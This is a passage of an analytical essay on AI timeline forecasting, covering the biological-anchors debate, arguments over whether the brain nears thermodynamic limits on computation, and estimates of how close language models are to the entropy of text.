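Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it published Cotra's forecast, answered Yudkowsky in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He argued that most of the critique attacked an assumption Cotra never made, that developers would build transformative AI by training one enormous network. The reply quotes Cotra's own answer, from a section of the 2020 report about other paths to transformative AI. Once developers can afford one particular route, it is plausible that somebody will have taken that route or a cheaper one. If T₁ is the date at which the big network becomes affordable and works, and T₂ is the date at which some other method does, then

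date of transformative AI = min(T₁, T₂) ≤ T₁

An unknown method can bring the date forward but can't delay it past T₁. By this reasoning, Cotra's probabilities should be too low. Cotra nevertheless treated them as roughly central estimates, partly because other obstacles could cause delay. In the next few years, developers might be able to afford the computing power before they had the right data or had tested the system enough. By 2075, someone would probably have found an entirely different approach.

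Karnofsky gave his own bounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He put the probability of transformative AI at about 50% by 2060, when developers should be able to afford even the very large training runs that Cotra considered. He put it at two in three by 2100, when they might afford as much computation as evolution used. He thought any probability below 10% by 2036 was hard to defend. He did not expect developers to use the brute-force method behind these figures, and he accepted that suitable data and training tasks might be harder to get than computing power.

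The bound holds only if the big network would work. When the imaginary Open Philanthropy in Yudkowsky's dialogue raises the upper-bound argument, he replies that a GPT-type network would probably stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In that case T₁ never arrives, and the inequality gives no limit. Karnofsky thought that something close to the existing design probably would work, given decades to improve it. Yudkowsky also faces the objection in the dialogue that if brute force would fail, he can't easily claim that Cotra's dates are predictably too late. He grants that there is "some justice" in this, but says that the method tells us little about the date and that his own view that AI will come sooner was reached in another way.

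Karnofsky also answered the comparison with electricity. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power for computation, if machines were just approaching the brain's power use as they began to see and recognise speech, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation is the better measure, and that people are more likely to match the brain's computation than its energy use. This is a good answer to the claim that the two comparisons are equally uninformative. It also means that the case for the anchors depends on the record of AI systems as well as on biology.

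### What new methods cost

New ideas may get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doublings continued because the number of researchers grew. If AI research follows the same pattern, r(t) will keep falling at the same rate only while research effort keeps rising.

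New methods that save computing power may also depend on it. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, which Alexander quotes, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that the computing power used for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, and the human labour by only a few. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments, and makes it worth developing methods that work only at large scale. If Shulman is right that this explains much of the progress in software, a shortage of chips would also slow the search for methods that need fewer of them.

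Anyone can say of any forecast that a better method may exist, but this alone gives neither a date nor a rate. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy points out that the same reasoning would have led Moravec in 1988 to expect AI even sooner than 2010, which would have made his forecast worse. Alexander adds that a change of method could also make AI arrive later than forecast. Moravec's date was too early partly because the methods that eventually worked needed enormous amounts of training computation, which hardly anyone expected in 1988. Yudkowsky replies that knowledge accumulates, so the computation needed to build AI by the most efficient known method should fall over time. This is a good reason to expect r(t) to fall, but the fall could take five years or fifty.

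The years since then have supported the direction of his criticism. In 2020, Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as software that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she raised the probability to 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concludes that the original forecast's largest error was assuming a far too slow rate of improvement in methods, and that using measured rates would move the estimate to about 2030. It is still too early to tell whether the forecast itself was right.

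People still disagree about whether this vindicates Yudkowsky's reasoning. Alexander sees no new paradigm so far and thinks progress came mostly from more computation and from improvements that fit into Cotra's framework as a faster rate of improvement. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that test-time compute, which lets a model work longer on each question, is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because it altered how performance grows with training compute. The same change makes Yudkowsky's prediction about GPT-type networks hard to judge. Models are now far beyond GPT-3 and GPT-4, but developers did more than enlarge the old design. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky called his critique clearly correct in retrospect and said its main message had been that nobody knew the date. That warning was reasonable, but it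 can't be scored as a forecast the way Cotra's dates can.

The argument from unknown methods is stronger when there is independent evidence that a much better method exists. Human learning provides that evidence for learning from experience. Cotra's short-horizon anchor assumes millions of years of experience, while a person becomes a capable adult in a few decades. Some way of learning therefore needs far less experience than the networks of 2020 did, even if nobody knows how to copy it. No example exists of a mind that equals a person's while using less computation than a brain, so Yudkowsky has to rely on general arguments that one is possible, including the claim that the brain works far from the limits of physics.

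## Whether the brain is close to the best that physics allows

Yudkowsky estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. After each spike, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane, which he took as a sign of great waste. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) argues instead that no conventional computer with the brain's power supply and cooling could do much better. The answer affects how fast AI might improve once it matches people. If computers can become a million times more efficient than the brain, Cannell expects about two decades of further hardware progress at the usual rate, which AI systems might complete in much less time. If the brain is already near the limit, most of the possible progress has to come before AI matches people.

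### What 20 watts can pay for

Carlsmith calculates an upper limit for the brain of about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second by dividing its power use, 20 watts, by kT ln 2 at body temperature (2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules). Synapses handle perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ signals a second, so the brain uses between 7 million and 70 million times kT ln 2 per signal. Cannell argues that nearly all of this apparent waste is unavoidable, for three reasons.

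One is reliability, because heat can flip a bit. By Sandberg's estimate, this happens with a probability of about e^(−E/kT) for a bit held by an energy barrier E. A barrier of kT ln 2 is useless because it gives an error half the time. At room temperature, a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts gives an error rate of about 2%, and one of 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Cannell gives 10⁻²⁵ for 1 electronvolt, but by this formula that rate would take about 1.5 electronvolts.) Conventional computers lose the barrier energy as heat with every operation, so Cannell counts 1 electronvolt as the energy needed for a reliable switch.

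Wires add to the cost. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about 1 nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron at these energies, and assumes that a bit costs the full switching energy again in every tile:

wire energy per bit ≥ E × length / (1 nanometre)

This gives about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre for reliable signals, or 10 for noisy ones that need error correction. The brain has around 10¹⁸ nanometres of wiring. At 10 bits per second and 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre, signalling takes

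10¹⁸ × 10 × 10⁻¹⁹ = 1 watt

The rest goes to the synapses, which use charged particles to multiply each incoming signal by a stored strength. If N particles cross on average, the actual number varies at random by about √N, so telling 2ⁿ levels apart takes about 2²ⁿ particles. Cannell assumes 8 bits of precision, which requires about 65,000 particles, and rounds up to 100,000. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, one multiplication uses 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, and the whole brain needs between 0.16 and 1.6 watts for its multiplications.

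| Event | Least energy on Cannell's assumptions (joules) | Events per second for 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit at kT ln 2 | 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ | 7 × 10²¹ |
| One reliable switch | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| One 8-bit analogue multiplication | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Sending one bit 1 millimetre | 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

Wires and synapses together need roughly 0.2 to 3 watts. Cannell assumes 10 watts for the brain and concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. With 20 watts, the gap is a factor of between 7 and 100. Both estimates are far below half a million. But reliability accounts for a factor of only 54, and the table shows that most of the argument depends on the energy needed for wires and analogue multiplication.

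Cannell applies the same reasoning to size and speed. He thinks the brain is probably about ten times wider than it needs to be, but a brain a tenth as wide with the same power would have to shed a hundred times as much heat through each square centimetre of its surface. Critics commenting on *Brain Efficiency* replied that coolant can carry heat to a radiator of any size. Cannell also estimates that a brain-like machine using 10 watts at the brain's top rate of 1,000 cycles a second would use 10 kilowatts at a million cycles a second. He put the graphics chips of 2021 within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own limit, not far from the factor of 200 that Ho and colleagues estimated for the H100.

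### Whether reliable erasure has to be expensive

In 2023 a writer using the name DaemonicSigil replied with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, on the discussion site LessWrong. The reply distinguishes the energy that holds a bit in place from the energy that ends up as heat. A barrier can be 40 kT high without each erasure releasing 40 kT as heat, because a carefully designed mechanism can recover most of the energy.

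DaemonicSigil worked out an example in *time and energy costs to erase a bit*. A particle sits in one of two states, 0 or 1, with a wall between them. To erase the bit, a machine lowers the wall, slowly raises the energy of state 1 so that the particle drifts into state 0, and then restores the wall. The particle has nearly always left state 1 before the energy there gets high, so the machine wastes little energy lifting it. The calculation gives heat of the order of kT and a very small chance of failure.

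Cannell objected that the wall is also made of particles that must stay reliably in place, so moving it must take about 40 kT too. He compared the machine to a row of dominoes, which takes almost no energy to knock over but much more to set up again. DaemonicSigil replied that the wall moves the same way every cycle, whatever the bit was, so its movement leaves no information to erase. DaemonicSigil's argument is better because Landauer's limit comes from losing information, not from movement.

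Cannell had taken the figure of 40 kT partly from Mike Frank, who works on reversible computing. Frank explained in the discussion that it applied to conventional designs, which discard the energy of the signal. Other procedures can get closer to kT ln 2, but they take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy that runs the controls. Boyd, Riechers and Crutchfield (2020), in *Refining Landauer’s Stack*, also find that if the controls follow a sequence that is the same forwards and backwards in time, the minimum heat grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. They therefore call for sequences that are not symmetric in time, such as DaemonicSigil's.

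Erasing many bits together reduces the energy needed per bit for reliable erasure. Suppose a memory of 100 bits has one state, all zeros, whose energy is 50 kT + 100 kT ln 2 below that of every other state. The memory will settle into that state with a failure probability of about e⁻⁵⁰, using 1.2 kT per bit. The figure of 1 electronvolt therefore reflects how nearly all computers are built, rather than a physical limit.

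### Whether the cost of a wire is a law of physics

Cannell's estimate for wires drew the most criticism. Moving a bit does not erase it, so thermodynamics sets no minimum energy use per millimetre. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy.

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist, attributed the energy used by chip wires to a choice of voltage. The energy needed to charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage, as in Ho and colleagues' formula. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal on a wire is easily distinguished from noise at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both. With a capacitance of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, charging a millimetre of wire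 to 500 millivolts takes about 32 femtojoules, which is in Cannell's range. At 0.7 millivolts it would take 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, or about 15 kT, which is half a million times less.

Cannell pointed out that his tile model predicts this same capacitance, one electron's charge per volt in each tile. He thought it almost impossible that the match was a coincidence. Byrnes thought it was one, and that it was less surprising than it looks because few combinations of physical constants have the right units. Even if the match isn't a coincidence, lowering the voltage still cuts the energy without changing the capacitance.

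To use such small signals, chipmakers would need either switches that respond to about a millivolt or billions of tiny converters to raise the voltage at each transistor. Byrnes lists several candidates, including mechanical switches that carry hundreds of electron charges, but does not expect any of them in commercial chips soon.

In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, and others added to the fund. Ege Erdil, one of the authors of the CMOS estimate, suggested testing the tile model on a real cable. Another entrant, spxtr, did the calculation for 100 metres of thick coaxial cable carrying 1 watt at 5 gigahertz. About nine tenths of the power turns into heat on the way. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, the cable could still deliver 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is

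0.9 / (1.6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre

This is less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure of 10 femtojoules. Cannell replied that thick wires require a longer tile, which lowers the limit to about 1 femtojoule, and that working cable equipment uses about that much. The cable's theoretical loss is still well below the revised limit, but that loss assumes perfect coding, and such a cable is too large for a chip or a skull. The example therefore shows that the limit doesn't hold for all wires, but leaves open how little energy small, dense wires could use.

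The prize went to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Erdil and spxtr. Gietelink Oldenziel judged entrants on how much they had added to the debate, not on who was right. But he wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) that he had started out sympathetic to Cannell's view and become much more sceptical, and that the tile model was probably invalid.

### How much work a synapse does

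In the prize discussion, Yudkowsky said he could not see how a synapse could come within a factor of a thousand of the limit, since a spike releases around 10,000 transmitter molecules and moves thousands of ions, all of which the cell then has to pump back. Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit. It also stores a strength, multiplies the signal by it and adjusts it with experience, and artificial networks need about 8 bits of precision to learn this way. Yudkowsky replied that this still did not explain why the job takes 10,000 molecules.

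The estimate depends heavily on the precision. The best measured value, 4.7 bits for synapses in the rat hippocampus, needs only about 2⁹·⁴ (700) particles by Cannell's formula, roughly a hundredth of the number for 8 bits. Cannell accepts that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but expects the few precise ones to use most of the energy. The formula also applies only to analogue multiplication. DaemonicSigil calculates that a digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers while erasing no more than 16 bits, which would take 0.32 electronvolts instead of several thousand. Cannell considers this unrealistic because a digital multiplier needs many switches and wires, which is a fair objection but concerns engineering rather than thermodynamics.

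Two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted for his estimate of the brain's computing power also doubted that the brain is near the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the fibre that carries its output. He expects this to be very far from the theoretical limit, although some processes in cells are highly efficient. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) gives the example of the nerves that carry a command to kick. They use far more energy than the command's few bits require, partly because such a complicated system needs redundancy.

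### Reversible and refrigerated machines

In the exchange with DaemonicSigil, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", meaning computers that erase bits as they go. He doubts that reversible computers will be practical at room temperature, because they have to keep their intermediate results and because small errors build up until the machine spends energy to remove them. DaemonicSigil replied that a claim about which inventions are practical shouldn't be presented as if it had the authority of thermodynamics.

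On Earth, cooling a conventional computer does not get around Landauer's limit. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit is about a quarter of what it is at room temperature. But a refrigerator needs at least 2.9 joules of work to move each joule of that heat into a room at 300 kelvin, so the minimum total energy is the same as at room temperature. The benefit of cooling is that some materials become superconductors, and wires made from them lose almost no energy.

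### Noise and wiring in living brains

Biologists have found good evidence that neurons are near a physical limit on how thin their axons can be. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* explains that a neuron's spikes are produced by ion channels, proteins so small that heat alone can open or shut them. Stiffer channels would be more reliable but would take more energy to operate, so neurons rely on many channels acting together. A thinner axon has room for fewer of them. In papers from 2005 and 2007, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, where one channel opening by accident can set off a spike. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six accidental spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

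Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises its speed by only about 40% (a factor of roughly √2). Quadrupling the speed would therefore take about 16 times the energy. As brains get larger, they need longer axons, and wiring takes up a growing share of their volume. According to Scientific American, communication already accounts for four fifths of the energy that the human cortex uses.

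These findings support Cannell's view that evolution had little room left to improve the neuron. They do not apply to other materials, so the brain could still be far from the best that physics allows. Copper has no ion channels, and a signal crosses a chip at a large fraction of the speed of light, about a million times as fast as in the fastest axon.

### What would settle the energy question

A single working device could show whether the brain is close to the physical limit. It would have to perform all of a synapse's functions at room temperature (storing about 5 bits, multiplying by them and updating them) and send the result as far as an axon does. The brain uses at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each such event. If the device used a thousandth of that, including the energy for its controls, the brain would clearly be far from the limit. A chip that signalled at a few millivolts would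 settle the narrower dispute about wires.

Researchers could also experiment on animals by reducing the number of transmitter molecules per spike tenfold. If the animals still perceived and learned normally, most of the energy would be unnecessary. If precision fell as Cannell's formula predicts and learning suffered, his account of the synapse would look much stronger.

Comparing the brain with present AI cannot show how close the brain is to the physical limit. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes brains as learning and adapting with orders of magnitude less energy than today's systems. This shows how much efficiency engineers could gain by matching the brain, but not how far they could improve beyond it.

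### Energy, algorithms and intelligence

Even if the brain uses close to the least possible energy per operation, it does not follow that its algorithms are close to the best possible or that human intelligence is close to the maximum. People often conflate these three claims.

A chip can use the least possible energy for every step and still run an inefficient algorithm, such as the multiplication method taught in school applied to million-digit numbers. Cannell therefore argues separately that the brain's algorithms are efficient. Yudkowsky treated the brain's limit of about 100 steps in a row as a handicap, but Cannell doubts that any method could recognise a scene in many fewer. He also notes that artificial networks trained on images learn early features much like those in the visual cortex, so engineers and evolution may have found the same solution.

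A computation that takes few steps can still require a lot of work. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* gave the example of calculating a sine. A program with only two clock cycles needs an enormous table of stored answers, while one with 200 cycles can calculate the answer with almost no memory. There might likewise be a way to recognise images that takes far fewer operations but needs a thousand steps in a row. That would take about a microsecond on a computer but ten seconds in a brain, at about 10 milliseconds per step, so evolution could hardly have used it. Cannell calls his argument about software softer than his argument about hardware, and he accepts that brains are probably inefficient at tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

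The claim about intelligence is even weaker. Human brains all run on about the same power, yet people differ greatly in what they can work out. Machines can also use more power than a brain does. Cannell estimated that with the right software, 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized model on 1 megawatt. Each copy would use 50 times as much power as a brain, at a cost of about $2,000 a year. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data centre could run 100,000 copies.

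His estimate for speed supports the same conclusion. On specialised hardware, a brain-like machine running a thousand times as fast as a brain would use 10 kilowatts. It would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost about $9,000 a year. Ordinary graphics chips could not do this, because they spend so much time and energy moving the model's parameters in and out of memory that adding chips lets more copies run without making each one faster.

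In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell argues against one scenario, in which an AI rewrites its own code, becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient and overwhelms humanity within days or hours. He does not claim that people are near the maximum. Commenters replied that an AI could get ahead by using more hardware, such as a brain the size of a factory. Cannell answered that chips and power stations take time to build. He calculated that all the power the world produces would support about 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each.

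## How close language models are to the entropy of text

No computer can predict text better than the entropy of the text allows. If language models are already close to that limit, further training can improve their predictions only a little. To judge how close they are, we need to know the loss of the best model and the entropy of the text. Anyone who has the model can measure its loss. Researchers have been trying to determine the entropy since 1948, but nobody has found a way to measure it directly.

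### Guessing and betting on the next letter

Shannon's 1948 estimate for English relied on the statistics of short runs of letters, but people who speak a language can also use grammar, idiom and meaning to predict what comes next. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon drew on that knowledge by having a subject guess a text one character at a time from an alphabet of 27 (the letters and the space). The subject guessed each character until he got it right. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times and the second 8 times.

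Shannon then replaced each character with the number of guesses the subject had needed. The resulting numbers, most of them 1, contain exactly as much information as the text, because someone who always guessed in the same order as the subject could turn them back into letters.

Let qᵢ be the share of characters that the subject finds on the ith guess. For an ideal guesser, who always tries the likeliest remaining character, the entropy H lies between two limits:

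Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The right-hand side is the entropy the numbers would have if they were independent. Any pattern among them would lower their entropy. The left-hand side is the entropy if, in every context, all the characters that could come next were equally likely.

Shannon's earlier source, whose four letters have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, shows why the limits differ. An ideal guesser finds half the letters on the first guess, a quarter on the second and an eighth on each of the last two. The formula gives limits of 1.25 and 1.75 bits, and the true entropy is 1.75. But a different source could produce the same guesses. Suppose that a quarter of the time the next letter is certain, a quarter of the time it is one of two equally likely letters, and half the time it is one of four. The entropy of that source is

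1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.25 bits

The counts of guesses are identical, so no amount of guessing can tell the two sources apart.

Shannon's main experiment used passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and the results gave a lower limit of 0.6 and an upper limit of 1.3 bits per character on the entropy. These figures are rough. The upper limit should never rise as the subject sees more of the text, yet it rose from 2.2 bits with five known letters to 2.8 with six, because 100 guesses are a small sample. The proof of the lower limit also assumes an ideal guesser, and no person guesses ideally, but Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the formula was loose enough for the limit to hold anyway.

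Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets. The subject divides some capital among the 27 characters at odds of 27 for 1, so a fraction b placed on the right character multiplies the capital by 27b. The best long-run strategy is to bet in proportion to the probabilities. If the capital starts at 1 and reaches Sₙ after n characters, the estimate is

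H = (1 − (1/n) log₂₇ Sₙ) log₂ 27

A subject who knows nothing and spreads the money evenly always has a capital of 1, so the entropy estimate is log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits. At an entropy of 1.25 bits, a perfect bettor's capital would grow about elevenfold with every letter. A bettor with the wrong probabilities earns less, so the estimate is too high on average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Betting therefore gives only an upper limit on the entropy. Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, report Cover and King's limit as 1.25 bits per character for the text that Shannon used. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives a range of 1.25 to 1.35.

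### Models as bettors

The probabilities a language model assigns to every possible token can serve as the bets in Cover and King's method. The model's loss in bits per character is therefore an upper limit on the entropy of the text, as *LLMZip* (2023) explains.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to estimate the entropy of English text. With 100 characters of context, the estimates for web pages fell within Shannon's bounds. Shannon had thought that the entropy levelled off at about that length, but the models' estimates were still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters. As the context grew, a larger share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable.

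That makes it hard to give English a single entropy. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg conjectured that the entropy per character keeps falling toward zero as the context grows. The web results are consistent with this, although the fall is much slower than his formula implies. Poems took more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia articles, and their entropy seemed to level off with longer context. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether such differences come from the writing itself or from what the models had seen in training. The fall with context, however, appears to be a property of the text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) finds that different kinds of network, given enough data, converge on the same curve.

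### The constant in a scaling law

Developers usually estimate the floor by extrapolation. They train models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fit a curve to the losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. E is what would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who proposed the formula in 2022, interpreted E as the entropy of natural text, as *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) recounts. Their fit, to more than 400 models of up to about 16 billion parameters, was

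L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

in nats per token. For Chinchilla, the model they went on to train with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/4,868 + 410.7/2,517 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

If the fitted scaling law is correct, 87% of Chinchilla's loss in 2022 was irreducible, and a larger model or more data could lower the loss by at most about 0.25 nats per token.

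Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. Without the original data, they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly, partly because rounding the last exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13%. Hoffmann's team also confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. The new fit was

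L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

| Fit | Floor | Size term for Chinchilla | Data term for Chinchilla | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The two formulas' predictions of Chinchilla's loss differ by only 2%, but the model is 0.25 nats above the floor under the first formula and 0.16 under the second. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 nats for their floor, so the original estimate is about four standard errors from theirs.

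Both formulas are now out of date, since they describe the networks and training text of 2022. The advice that came with them, to increase model size and training data together, has held up better than the constants, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice.

### What recent fits say about the floor

Fits from 2025 and 2026 give different values for E, partly because E depends on the dataset. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits the Chinchilla formula and gets 1.857 for Wikipedia and 1.367 for Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories that a language model wrote.

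The comparison with Shannon's limits also depends on the tokenizer. A floor of 1.69 nats per token is 2.44 bits per token. That is 0.81 bits per character if the average token is 3 characters long, which is within Shannon's limits, but 0.54 if the average is 4.5 characters, which is below them. A longer context can also lower the floor.

Even with all of this held fixed, the estimated floor depends on which formula is used for the curve. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to the same training runs on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gives a substantial floor, while one called Farseer gives a floor close to zero. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a third formula, which predicts the losses of larger runs better than Chinchilla's in most of the paper's tests.

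Over the range where anyone has data, a loss curve about to level off looks much like one that will keep falling slowly. Raising the floor, E, makes the rest of the loss appear to fall faster, so a higher floor with larger exponents can fit the data about as well as a lower floor with smaller ones. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving this constant out of the fit for six models from one family changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) sets the floor to different values and finds that lowering it reduces every fitted exponent. In networks with a separate image encoder, however, the exponent for images with text stays about twice the one for text alone, even with the floor near zero.

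Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this ambiguity can change a forecast. They took four published sets of training runs, including the points recovered from the Chinchilla chart, and looked for every curve that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure. Then they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in the data. The compute needed to reach the same target loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Better optimisation can remove some of this spread, but on an artificial dataset, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

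E therefore estimates the loss at which one family of networks stops improving, and is not a measurement of the entropy. Even with a perfect fit, that loss could be higher than the entropy if those networks can't learn some pattern at any size. Every model's measured loss is an upper limit on the entropy, but nobody has a corresponding lower limit, because Shannon's lower limit holds only for a guesser who ranks every option perfectly.

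*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates how close language models are to the entropy of text. The best model it measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte with 512 bytes of context. Extrapolating from the losses of publicly released models gives a floor of 0.593, so Kimi would be about 7% above it. I trust the 0.638 much more than the 7%, because the 7% depends on the extrapolated floor. The paper also repeats its calculations with the floor set as high as Kimi's own loss, which would leave no gap. Kimi's loss is about half of Cover and King's estimate of 1.25 bits per character, although the texts differ and Kimi had to predict capitals and punctuation as well as their 27 characters.

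### OpenAI's unknown floor

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed limits on AI development based on them. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test set is a fixed snapshot of company code, so its lowest achievable loss would differ from that of English prose. Mint reports that Pachocki concedes, among other drawbacks, that OpenAI does not know the inherent entropy of the test data. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach that entropy, but also expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

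Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.80 to 0.75 nats per token. The model has closed an eighth of the remaining gap if the floor is 0.40, and half of it if the floor is 0.70. With the exponents of the 2024 Chinchilla refit, which may not suit OpenAI's data, closing an eighth of the gap takes about twice the original training compute, and closing half takes about 50 times the original. OpenAI therefore can't tell from the loss alone how large a step the improvement was.

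The second half, about intelligence, is a conjecture, though there is a plausible reason for it. In a solution of 1,000 tokens that ends in a one-token answer, a model that cannot do the problem might give the right answer a probability of 1%, and a model that can might give it 99%. Their losses on that token differ by ln 99, or 4.6 nats, which averages out to only 0.0046 nats per token over the whole solution. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common facts, much of what remains to learn may be in rare tokens like this one. But a model could also lower its average loss by 0.0046 nats by learning how a company formats its files. The average loss does not distinguish between the two, so only tests of ability can support the conjecture.

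### Predicting people and matching them

People are poor predictors of text, so their performance does not mark the entropy floor either. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, and even a model with only 125 million parameters beat every one of them. Practice hardly helped, as seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, over about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of the gap, which narrowed considerably when only whole words counted.

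A first guess reveals nothing about the other probabilities a person has in mind, and nobody can write down 50,000 of them. A second experiment therefore showed 54 people a passage and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The participants stated how likely each candidate was. Each answer gives the ratio r(x) between a person's probability for a candidate x and for the real token y. A person's probabilities have to add up to 1, so

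h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x)

where h(y) is the person's probability for the real token and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from a sample of likely candidates. By this measure too, people did worse than GPT-2 small. The exact figure means little, because people are bad at stating probabilities and some found the scoring hard to understand. It is still better evidence than an earlier claim that people have a perplexity of about 12, which came from extrapolating ratings of how human various sentences seemed.

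People nevertheless write far better than GPT-2, because writing requires only one good continuation, not a probability for every continuation that somebody might have chosen. An author can name a character's dog without knowing how common each name is, but a predictor needs that information. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that models may predict text better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor may still plan poorly.

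Predicting a text can also take more reasoning than writing it did. Suppose someone multiplies two large primes and publishes the product, followed by the primes. The multiplication takes an instant, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, a chemist reads a melting point off an instrument, but a model has to work it out from the structure of the molecule. To reach the entropy of human text, a model would need to make such inferences wherever the preceding text implies the answer, and some of them are far beyond any writer's ability. Yet the same model would continue a weak student's essay with more weak writing, because that is the best prediction. A model could match people at most kinds of work while its loss was still well above the entropy of text, and that entropy sets no limit on a program such as AlphaZero, which does not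 learn from text.

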